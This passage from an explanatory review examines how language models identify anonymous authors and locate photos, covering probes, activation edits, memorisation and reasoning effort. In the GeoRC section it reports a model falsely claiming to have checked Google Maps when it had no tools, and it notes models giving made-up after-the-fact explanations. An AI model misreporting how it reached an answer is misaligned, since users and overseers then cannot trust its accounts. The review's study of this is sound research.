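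Real models are also not ideal predictors. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule that any consistent Bayesian must follow, roughly that forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as more data arrive. This counts against a literal reading of Xie and colleagues' claim. But the explanation of authorship attribution only requires a model to shift its predictions in roughly the right direction when it sees evidence about the author.

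A more serious problem is that knowing one writer may improve predictions too little for a model to learn to recognise them. At 0.07 bits per word, better predictions of a writer with 100,000 published words would save about 7,000 bits. Spread over the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training, that is about 0.00000002 bits per token. A network has limited capacity, and training tends to use it first for patterns that improve predictions more often. We would therefore expect models to recognise prolific writers first and to need more capacity for obscure ones. This argument does not establish the threshold at which a writer becomes worth learning.

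Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a model has learned. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with artificial documents, larger models were better at learning from a prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

Finally, people mostly use models after post-training, which changes how the models answer. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) asked models whether the same programmer had written two pieces of code. The pretrained version of Llama 3 8B mostly replied that it was not sure, and scored only about 5%. A version trained to follow instructions scored much higher, ranking third among all the models tested. Post-training may have improved the skill, or only made the model answer more often. The researchers note that the pretrained version might have answered more often with a better prompt.

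Post-training can also make a model refuse to identify people, or give it a strong style of its own. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers, in some cases after reading five posts by the target blogger. By an automatic measure of style, its imitations resembled the target blogger's writing less than other bloggers' posts did. However, a model that is bad at imitating writers could still be good at recognising them.

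## What happens inside the model, and do its explanations report it?

Inferring who wrote a text and where can help a model predict it, but a network can sometimes predict text well without representing either. To find out what a model has learned, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. They can also ask the model how it reached its answer, which is much easier but much less reliable.

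### Reading coordinates from activations

A linear probe is a simple function that researchers fit to read a quantity from a model's activations. Suppose a model has just processed the name of a city, and h₁ to hₙ are the activations in one of its layers. A probe for latitude is a weighted sum of them:

latitude ≈ b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that bring the probe's estimates closest to the known latitudes of a set of cities, then test the probe on other cities. They don't change the language model. A weighted sum is a simple calculation, so if the probe works on those other cities, the activations probably contain the latitude in a fairly direct form.

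Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted such probes to Meta's Llama 2 models. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, and ran each name through the models. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.91 on world places left out of its training. Other probes predicted the year a historical figure died (0.84) and the release date of a song, film or book (0.89). More elaborate probes hardly improved on these scores.

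The map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, fitting the probe could still assign each country its own latitude, and the probe would score well even though the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe and tested it on that country. The probes placed the missing country in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but not in the right spot. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the models have a map in their own coordinates, which a probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude.

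Another worry is that the spelling of a place name can reveal a lot about its location, since "San" or "-grad" already suggests a part of the world. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well only the sequences of two to four characters in each name predict the coordinates. The table compares this method's R² with that of the probes.

| Basis of the prediction | World | United States | New York City |
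|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the name | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Activations of Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Activations of Llama 2 70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

A fairer measure of the model's contribution is how much the probe explains of the variation that the letters don't. For world places and the largest model, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. The evidence therefore still supports the maps of the world and the United States, but not the map of New York, because 0.36 is within the margin of error of the score from letters alone, and many names in that dataset contain a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested, partly because the largest model scored better on New York, that models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but their data do not show that any model had begun to do so.

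### Does the model use its map?

A probe may detect information that the model never uses, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. To test whether the model uses this information, they looked for individual units whose weights closely matched the probe's, and switched them off one at a time in the smallest model. Switching off one unit made the model worse at predicting the climate codes of tropical towns, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna. But they list only the ten worst-affected passages for each unit, so it is unclear how much the model depends on these units in general.

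In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested how changing a model's internal representation of location affects its answers. They gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, a place name followed by "is located in the country of". When they changed the activations partway through the network so that the location decoded by a probe moved further and further from the true one, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. When they moved the decoded location closer to the true one instead, accuracy rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, which they attribute to the model already doing about as well as it could.

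The collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large enough change to the activations might disrupt the later layers for reasons unrelated to geography. In a more specific edit, the researchers changed the activations for Tokyo to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires, then used a separate classifier to predict the country from the model's last layer. The scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, as expected if the model uses location, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

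Even an edit that changes the answer does not show what the model normally relies on. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From? (2026)* suggests also checking whether the edit resembles the activations the model itself produces when the fact is different. Edits can also be unreliable. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models (2025)*, which concerns the positions of objects in a scene, edits for "above", "below" and "left" each worked in all 100 trials, but edits for "behind" worked in only 5.

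De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, copied activations from one sentence into another instead of pushing them in a direction found by a probe. One sentence placed a British town "near the city of", and the other placed it, for example, "two hundred miles from the city of". If the copied activations make the model continue the second sentence more like the first, they carry information about distance. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the effect was strongest in the early layers, at the end of the number. It was weaker at the words that followed and spread across more of the network. The researchers call these results preliminary.

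So text models represent where well-known places are, at least at the scale of countries and states, and they probably make some use of this. None of these experiments used photos. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study in which Goh and colleagues found units that respond to particular regions of the world in models that handle both images and text. But finding such units does not show how a model gets from a picture of a beach to its name.

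### Maps drawn from answers

In 2025 a blogger found a way to draw a model's map of the world without access to its activations, so the method also worked on commercial models. The blogger gave language models a latitude and longitude and asked whether the spot was land or water, repeating this every 2 degrees across the globe, for about 16,000 questions per map. Each question was a separate conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. Each location became a pixel, shaded by the probability the model assigned to "Land" compared with "Water". Where a company did not reveal these probabilities, the blogger usually estimated them by asking several times and counting the answers.

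In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, larger models drew more detailed maps. The model with 500 million parameters put land everywhere. At 1.5 billion, the map only distinguished the northeast from the southwest. At 7 billion, the Americas and Oceania separated from Eurasia as rounded blobs. Africa and South America took shape in a larger model, and the outlines sharpened as size increased further. Other factors also mattered. A Qwen model adapted for programming drew a much worse map than the general version built on the same base, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the older Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

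The smooth blobs are the most interesting result because they suggest that the small models fill in the gaps between places they have learned. A model that has learned that there is land at 12° and 14° east on some parallel will also answer "land" at 13°. If the models had only memorised the coordinates of particular places, land would probably appear as spots around major cities, whose coordinates appear most often in text.

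This does not require the model to have any concept of a continent, because neural networks tend to give similar answers to similar numbers. The large models' maps are harder to interpret. A detailed coastline could come from many memorised coordinates, from better interpolation between them, or from both, and the pictures do not show which. A pixel is more than 200 km wide at the equator, so a good map of this kind does not show that a model could locate a street.

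The maps may also understate how much geography models have learned. Many people who could sketch Australia from memory would struggle to say whether a pair of coordinates lies inside it. One reader of the experiment had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to write code to draw the outlines of countries, including New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and concluded that it had learned more geography than the land-or-water questions showed.

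### What models represent about people

Chatbots seem to adjust their answers to the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the basis of this inside a chat version of Llama 2. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and fitted probes to the activations at the last word of that sentence. The probes chose the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

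The text alone is enough to explain the probes' accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences from the conversations, without using the model's activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The invented users were written to reveal the attribute, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model forms a representation of its user.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also edited the activations, which gives better evidence. For each attribute, they asked the chatbot 30 questions and produced a pair of answers to each, with the attribute set to opposite values. GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which setting in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

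The researchers fitted a second set of probes to the end of the user's last message. These probes identified the attributes slightly less accurately than the first set, but edits using their directions succeeded more often. How easily researchers can read a quantity is therefore a poor guide to how much that quantity affects the answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study whether a model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn, without labels, to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. In Gemma 2, they found one feature that is active on the names of players, films, cities and songs that the model can recall facts about, and another that is active on names it can't recall facts about. The Beatles song "Yellow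 Submarine" activates the first feature, and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine" activates the second.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. A mechanism like this might explain why models' ratings of how familiar they are with a person predict whose writing they can identify, but nobody has shown that it does. These features also respond to a name already in the text, whereas in authorship attribution the model has to produce the name.

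No one appears to have found the representation of an individual author that a general-purpose model uses to name that person. The closest results involve easier distinctions. Andreas used a small network's internal state to distinguish three invented types of author, and Fan and colleagues did the same for 13 *Guardian* journalists. *Represented but misread (2026)* uses linear probes to look for information about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Looking for the Inner Music (2025)* examines a model that can identify who wrote a short literary passage, and finds that word order and pronoun use help define an author's style.

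Garg's objection would also apply to a probe that identifies authors, because the text alone contains so much evidence of who wrote it. Mosteller and Wallace separated Hamilton from Madison by counting common words, so a probe that tells them apart would not show that the model represents either man. It would be more convincing if editing Claude's activations, without changing Piper's column, made Claude name a different writer.

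### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers can't yet trace how the network produces these answers, so it is tempting to treat the models' own explanations as evidence. For photos, *GeoRC* compares these explanations with those of human experts. Three GeoGuessr players, one of them the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 chains of reasoning about 500 Street View scenes. They listed the clues that had led them to a country, such as the shape of a roadside post or the spacing of dashes on the road. A language model then scored how closely other explanations of the same scenes matched theirs, from 0 to 100.

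| Source of the explanation | Agreement with experts | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 | 64% |
| A language model told the location but not shown the photo | 18 | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than one of the experts, but its explanations were much less like the experts'. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model but was the least accurate of the commercial ones, so better explanations did not always come with better accuracy. Qwen named the right country for nearly two thirds of the scenes, but its explanations were hardly better than those of a model that was not shown the photo.

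Some explanations mentioned signs or buildings that were not in the picture. Others were too vague to help, such as a remark that the sky was blue or the road well maintained. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right country and said it had confirmed the exact location by searching Google Maps, but it had no access to any tools and had made no such search. The researchers argue that models tend to settle on an answer and then produce clues to justify it.

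The scores measure how far a model's explanation agrees with an expert's, which does not directly show whether the explanation reports what caused the answer. A model could name the right country because of a pattern in the vegetation that no expert mentioned. The experts' explanations also agreed only partly with one another, and sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have. When a model describes a map search it never made, that is stronger evidence that its explanation misreports the cause, since the search cannot have contributed to the answer.

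Piper came to a similar view about authorship, and in The Argument describes many of the models' reasons as nonsense. Claude justified its guess about the film review by saying that effective altruists, a movement Piper is associated with, famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT said that the college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complicated policy ideas. Piper thinks that the models pick up tiny habits of prose and that their explanations are "manufactured after the fact". This fits earlier research, cited by Chen and colleagues, showing that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

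The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected look much better. The researchers extracted factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 of the ICML reviews. Gemini 4 Argon, using Google Search, found outside support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. Argon was also one of the four models being checked, so it may have been too lenient, but the models evidently didn't invent most of their claims.

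Claude Fable 5.2 was also right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it discussed the form and layout of the review. Discussion of form and layout had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

But a true claim may still have played no part in the answer. Suppose a model identifies a reviewer from habits of phrasing that it cannot describe. Once it has the name, it can truthfully state that this person works on a problem the review discusses, and give that as its reason. A model can justify a wrong name in the same way, and this probably happened often, since none of the four models named the right ICML reviewer even half the time.

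The kind of evidence a model cites correlates with whether it names the right person, for a similar reason. A model that recognises somebody has specific facts to mention, but otherwise it may have little to discuss except the layout. A reader can therefore treat the kind of evidence as a rough sign of whether the name is right, without assuming that the model used that evidence to choose the name.

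A better test is to change the clue that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this for a different task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it came before modern language models. The researchers replaced every year in 190 dated texts with 2026 and compared the model's verdicts on who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose. At most four of Opus's 190 verdicts changed on either question, no more than when the researchers repeated the question without changing the text. The date was evidently not decisive, even though Opus sometimes cited it. The dates did matter for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which switched its verdict on the ideas to AI for 29 texts after the change.

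The mention of vodka in the message that Claude answered in Russian was another obvious clue that turned out not to be decisive. Nobody has published a comparable test of the clues that models cite when they name an author.

Writing an explanation does sometimes seem to help a model reach its answer, even if the explanation is not a full account of how it did so. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to list its observations as well as give a verdict, it became more than 10 percentage points better at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose.

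Human experts may not have much more insight into their own skill than the models do. People can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say how, and an experienced GeoGuessr player may know that a road looks Brazilian before noticing the poles beside it. The experts in *GeoRC* wrote down the clues they could put into words, and the researchers leave the study of the experts' tacit knowledge to future work. Piper similarly says that the models understand what they are doing no better than Piper does.

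The experts' explanations do offer evidence that others can check. Anyone can look for the yellow and black stripes at the end of a bridge in Panama and find out whether other countries use them. This makes the explanation useful even if the expert recognised the country in some other way. Mosteller and Wallace's reasons could be tested further. The two calculated their answer from the word counts they cited, so anyone could change the counts and see exactly how the answer would change.

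## How much comes from general ability and how much from the training data?

These skills may come with general intelligence, so that a model which sees and reasons well enough will be able to locate photos and recognise writers. But a model might also succeed because its training data included a lot of the writer's prose or many pictures of the place, or because its developers trained it for the task without saying so. A model's own account of how it found an answer can't settle which explanation is right, and the pattern of its successes and failures is better evidence.

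### Writers with more text online

Desai and colleagues sorted the Reddit comments in their study by how often each writer had posted in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026. The table gives the percentage of comments for which each model named the right account.

| Writer's posts in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
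| None | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 13 |

Stories followed the same pattern. The researchers measured how well known each author was by counting their ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of the stories by writers with no Goodreads profile, 50% of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 of those by writers with more than 10,000.

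A model could produce these trends without recognising anyone's prose. If it attributed every comment about C++ to the forum's busiest contributor, it would also do better on busy users, and Mills suspected Claude of doing something similar. But such a model would also misattribute everyone else's C++ comments to that contributor, whereas Fable's confident answers were rarely wrong.

The same study includes a cleaner test of exposure, using texts written by AI models. Fable identified the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It still identified the right company almost every time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable's general ability was the same throughout, but only the older models' writing had had much time to spread online under their names. Newer models may also be harder to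 tell apart, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The evidence for photos is less systematic. Models do best on places that many people photograph, which are the counterpart of prolific writers in author identification. After o3 placed their photo of Kyrgyzstan in Colorado, one reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten suspected that the training data held a hundred times as many pictures of Colorado's mountains as of Kyrgyzstan's. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's error at each place with the number of public photos taken nearby.

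### Asking a model whom it knows

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so posting activity and book ratings are only rough substitutes for exposure. Desai and colleagues therefore also gave the models just a name or username and asked how familiar they were with that person, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaging two answers per person. Fable 5.2 recognised none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

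To compare these ratings with posting activity, the researchers used AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen Reddit account that the model identified has a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that it didn't, with a tie counting as half. A useless rating scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For Opus 5.5, the familiarity rating scored 0.89 and posting activity over the previous 12 months scored 0.78, so ranking by activity would put such a pair in the wrong order twice as often as ranking by familiarity. Even among accounts that posted about equally often, Opus identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated 1.5 or higher, and at most 14% of the others.

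A familiarity rating is an imperfect measure of exposure, though, because a better model may recall more about a name from the same data. The best sign that exposure matters is that one model's ratings also predict another's success. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of the public reviews by people whose familiarity Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated 1.5 or higher, and for 4.5% of the rest. Anthropic and Google trained these models separately, so the ratings and the successes probably both depend on how much text by or about each person is on the web.

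The researchers also searched Dolma, an open collection of web text, for each ICML reviewer's name near the name of a machine-learning conference. The number of matches had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable recognised that person's reviews. This correlation is weak, but stronger than those for a reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). Dolma is also only a stand-in for whatever data Anthropic used to train Fable.

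Opus 5.5 seems to have learned many Reddit usernames without learning much about how their owners write. In one experiment, it rated 385 accounts as familiar, but it had failed to identify 219 of them from their real comments. Given only the usernames and forums, Opus wrote two comments in each person's style and was then asked who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts it had identified from real comments, but for only 4% of the 219.

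A model can also recognise someone to whom it has given a low rating. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for accounts that it had rated below 1.5.

### What extra thinking adds

Users can often set how much a model reasons in text before it answers. If models worked out who wrote a text by general reasoning, more reasoning should help with any writer. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy (%) at each level of reasoning effort.

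| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A little familiar | 8 | 7 | 18 | 38 |
| Moderately familiar | 70 | 72 | 71 | 85 |
| Very familiar | 88 | 90 | 90 | 89 |

Extra reasoning helped most when Fable had memorized a little about an account. It had almost no effect when Fable had memorized a lot, and it seldom made up for having memorized nothing.

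The researchers report two sets of figures for the slightly familiar group. Accuracy rises from 8.0% to 38.2% in their results table, but from 8.4% to 44.2% in their text. The figures in the text match the 35.8-point gain they calculated by comparing the same items at both settings. The table probably includes every comment that Fable answered at each setting, and the text only those it answered at both. These two sets of comments could easily differ, because the researchers ran this experiment through Claude Code, where Fable declines to answer much more often than through the API. The group had only 19 accounts, so the gap between 38% and 44% amounts to about one account.

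The pattern was weaker in the other models. Opus 5.5 gained 21 points on accounts it knew a little and 12 on those it knew very well. Argon gained 12 and 11 points, respectively. All three models improved overall, but the evidence that thinking helps most with half-known writers comes mainly from the two Claude models.

Fable had a large lead over Opus on Reddit, where Fable ran at high effort and Opus at medium. In the experiment, moving from medium to high effort raised Fable's accuracy by only about one point across all accounts it had some familiarity with. Nearly all of its lead must therefore come from something else, such as a better memory or more Reddit text in its training data.

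Thinking helps a model name a username, even though logic alone cannot deduce one. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with trivia. The study used three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, and asked mostly simple questions, such as the year in which a particular scientist entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With up to 100 attempts at each question, reasoning produced many correct answers that the models hardly ever gave without it.

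Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, because the model also recalled related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave the wrong name if it answered immediately and the right one if it listed the kings first. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the names of the first nine. But when its reasoning included an invented fact, the model was less likely to reach the right answer than in attempts at the same question without one.

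Similarly, when a model considers who wrote an unsigned comment, recalling a forum's regular contributors and what each tends to argue may make it easier to retrieve a username it only faintly remembers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated what models have stored from what they can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

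When models failed on rare facts, the problem was mostly recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles, but it could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% of the stored facts from popular articles. Thinking helped models trained to reason recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they showed no sign of having stored. This fits Fable's results on Reddit well. The backward questions were also harder for nearly all the models. This is another case of the reversal curse, which may make it harder for them to name authors.

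Varying the reasoning effort is a poor test of how much general intelligence contributes to these tasks, because much of the effect of reasoning is to help the model recall what it has memorised. Larger models also memorise more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of Wikipedia facts that a model had stored rose from 15% with 1 billion parameters to 77% with 27 billion. If the same holds for people's writing, a larger model can learn to recognise someone from fewer posts.

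### Do generally stronger models do better?

If general intelligence explained these skills, the models that are best at other tasks should also be best at these. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from published scores, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, acknowledges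 that no single number can capture what a model can do.

Epoch AI includes GeoBench, the leaderboard for locating photos, in the index, so a correlation between the two would be partly circular. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These medians do not measure how closely GeoBench in particular follows general capability. They may also overstate how closely benchmarks are related, because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

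The link to general ability may be looser for photos. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller pattern in benchmark scores, in which models that are unusually good at acting as agents tend to be worse at vision. In Goedecke's comparison, o3 located photos better than two much later OpenAI models, which is also evidence against a close link.

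Anthropic's study of military tasks gives a clearer example. Its models located photos and wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Opus 5's software hit the target in 20% of launches, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview's and 10% for Mythos 5's. But Opus 5 was the worst of the three at locating photos, with a median error four to five times as large as the others'. Engineering ability is evidently not enough to make a model good at geolocation. Anthropic partly attributes the Mythos models' lead in geolocation to their knowledge of the world, which depends heavily on training data.

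Desai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models between the Epoch index and accuracy at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The figure does not cover naming the person who wrote a text, which they tested on only six models, too few for a reliable correlation.

Their results suggest that general ability leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly better than Opus 5.5 at identifying who wrote stories, but it recognised only 9% of the private reviews contributed by six researchers, while Opus recognised 41%. Both ran at medium effort. If the two differed only in general ability, the same model should have done better on both tasks. Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data would explain this more easily. The results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon also suggest that general ability isn't enough to explain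 performance. Carbon was nine points better than Argon at judging whether a text's ideas came from a human or an AI, but their scores were within two points of each other on all five kinds of text that both tried to attribute to people.

### Did developers train for it?

Daniel Kang, in a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suggests that OpenAI probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr. Kang's rule of thumb is that if anyone can think of a task with an easily checked answer, OpenAI has probably used it for reinforcement learning. Scott Alexander finds this plausible because the game is hard, comes with almost unlimited examples and might teach reasoning useful elsewhere. If o3 was trained this way, its success at geolocation would be no more a sign of general intelligence than a chess program's success at chess.

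Alexander also gives the main evidence against this. On a benchmark called DeepGuessr, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as OpenAI's reasoning models, although Alexander expected them to have had less post-training, probably too little to include GeoGuessr. The gap was also small in the street-view test by Jay and colleagues, where GPT-4o's median error was about a fifth larger than that of o1, a reasoning model.

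This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning on GeoGuessr produced most of the skill, but it can't rule out a smaller contribution. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on photos with coordinates too. If it trained o3 on such tasks and later dropped them, that would explain why GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse on Goedecke's photos, but many other changes in training would explain it too.

Alan Ritter says OpenAI commented on GPT-4's geolocation ability when it released the model with vision, so the company had at least considered the ability by then. Anthropic measured geolocation as a risk and has added classifiers to block the use of its models for military targeting. However, testing for an ability is different from training for it, and a company can worry about a skill that its own training has improved.

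Kang's rule would also cover authorship, because a byline is as easy to check as a pair of coordinates. This is a weakness in the argument, since by the same reasoning developers would have trained for almost anything with a known answer. There is also some weak evidence against deliberate training for authorship. Through Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments, and when it refused, it mostly cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Anthropic would have had little reason to train a model to name anonymous writers and also make it reluctant to do so.

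Developers could truthfully deny having trained a model for geolocation or author identification even if choices they made for other purposes had considerably strengthened those skills. If developers collect more text from programming forums to improve a model's code, as Desai and colleagues suspect, they also make programmers easier to identify. Training a model to examine charts or small print could improve its geolocation even if no exercise involved a map.

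Outsiders can't check which photos, posts and exercises a commercial model was trained on. They also can't compare its performance before and after post-training, which would show roughly how much each stage of training contributed. The developers could make that comparison, as could anyone using an open-weight model whose makers publish both versions.

### How the explanations combine

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the skill comes from ability and what percentage from data, but the two multiply. Following the distinction that Calderon and colleagues draw, the chance that a model names a writer is roughly

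p(named) = p(stored) × p(recalled | stored)

Suppose a model has stored the style of half the writers in a forum and can recall the name for 40% of those, so it names 20% of all the writers. Storing every writer's style would raise this to 40%, as would doubling its recall. Doing both would raise it to 80%. The improvement from 20% to 80% can't be divided into a share for storage and a share for recall, because each change adds more when the other has also happened. Storage itself depends on both the amount of text and the size of the model.

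Which authors a model can name depends largely on their exposure on the public web, and a more capable model needs less of it. Even the best model recognised almost none of the authors it had no memory of. But exposure can't be the only factor, because among the busiest users, Fable 5.2's success rate was five times Sol's at the same level of posting activity. It is unknown whether the rest of the difference comes from better learning or from a larger share of Reddit in the training data. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone trained these models to name authors.

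General ability can contribute more to geolocation than to author identification, because a model can often infer the country or region from plants, road markings and the language on signs without having seen that spot before. Having seen the place in training probably matters more for finding the exact beach or pub. OpenAI may have deliberately trained its models to locate photos, especially o3, but the results for GPT-4o suggest that much of the skill would have developed without such training.

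Inferring where a writer lives depends least on whether the training data covered that person. In Anthropic's Twitter test, models usually identified the right metropolitan area for people they had evidently not memorised, because the tweets contained clues such as street names and sports teams, which many other people have written about. The six models had similar errors, so most large models probably now have enough information about places for the task.

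## Do such abilities appear suddenly, and can their arrival be predicted?

Developers can predict an ability by testing smaller models if it grows gradually as models get larger, but not if it appears suddenly. Wei and colleagues argued that emergent abilities appear in jumps that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers, and that the models improve smoothly.

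### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a test counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

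When the test scores only whole answers, the first model seems to lack the ability and the third seems to have it. The same three models would show steady progress if the test gave credit for each correct token.

The same reasoning applies to three-digit addition, where accuracy jumped from under 1% in the smaller GPT-3 models to 8% and then 80% in the two largest. If every answer had four digits and the model got each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean it got 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. The conversion is rough because some answers have three digits and a missed carry can spoil more than one digit. But random guessing would get only 10% of digits right, so the smaller models may already have been learning to add when their scores were close to zero. The rise from 53% to 95% is still large, so all-or-nothing scoring probably explains only part of the jump.

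Desai and colleagues asked 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 whether a human or an AI had written a text's prose, and which had come up with its ideas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a sample of 860 texts.

| Model | Prose | Ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55 | 54 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75 | 80 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94 | 97 | 91 |

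Random guessing would score 50% on each question and 25% on both, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance. In two years the score for getting both right more than tripled, while the score on each question less than doubled. The score for both rises faster because it requires two correct answers, and a test that requires all ten tokens of an answer to be correct exaggerates progress much more.

### When the jump is real

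In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues defended the idea that abilities emerge suddenly. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. This also happened with scores that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have caused it.

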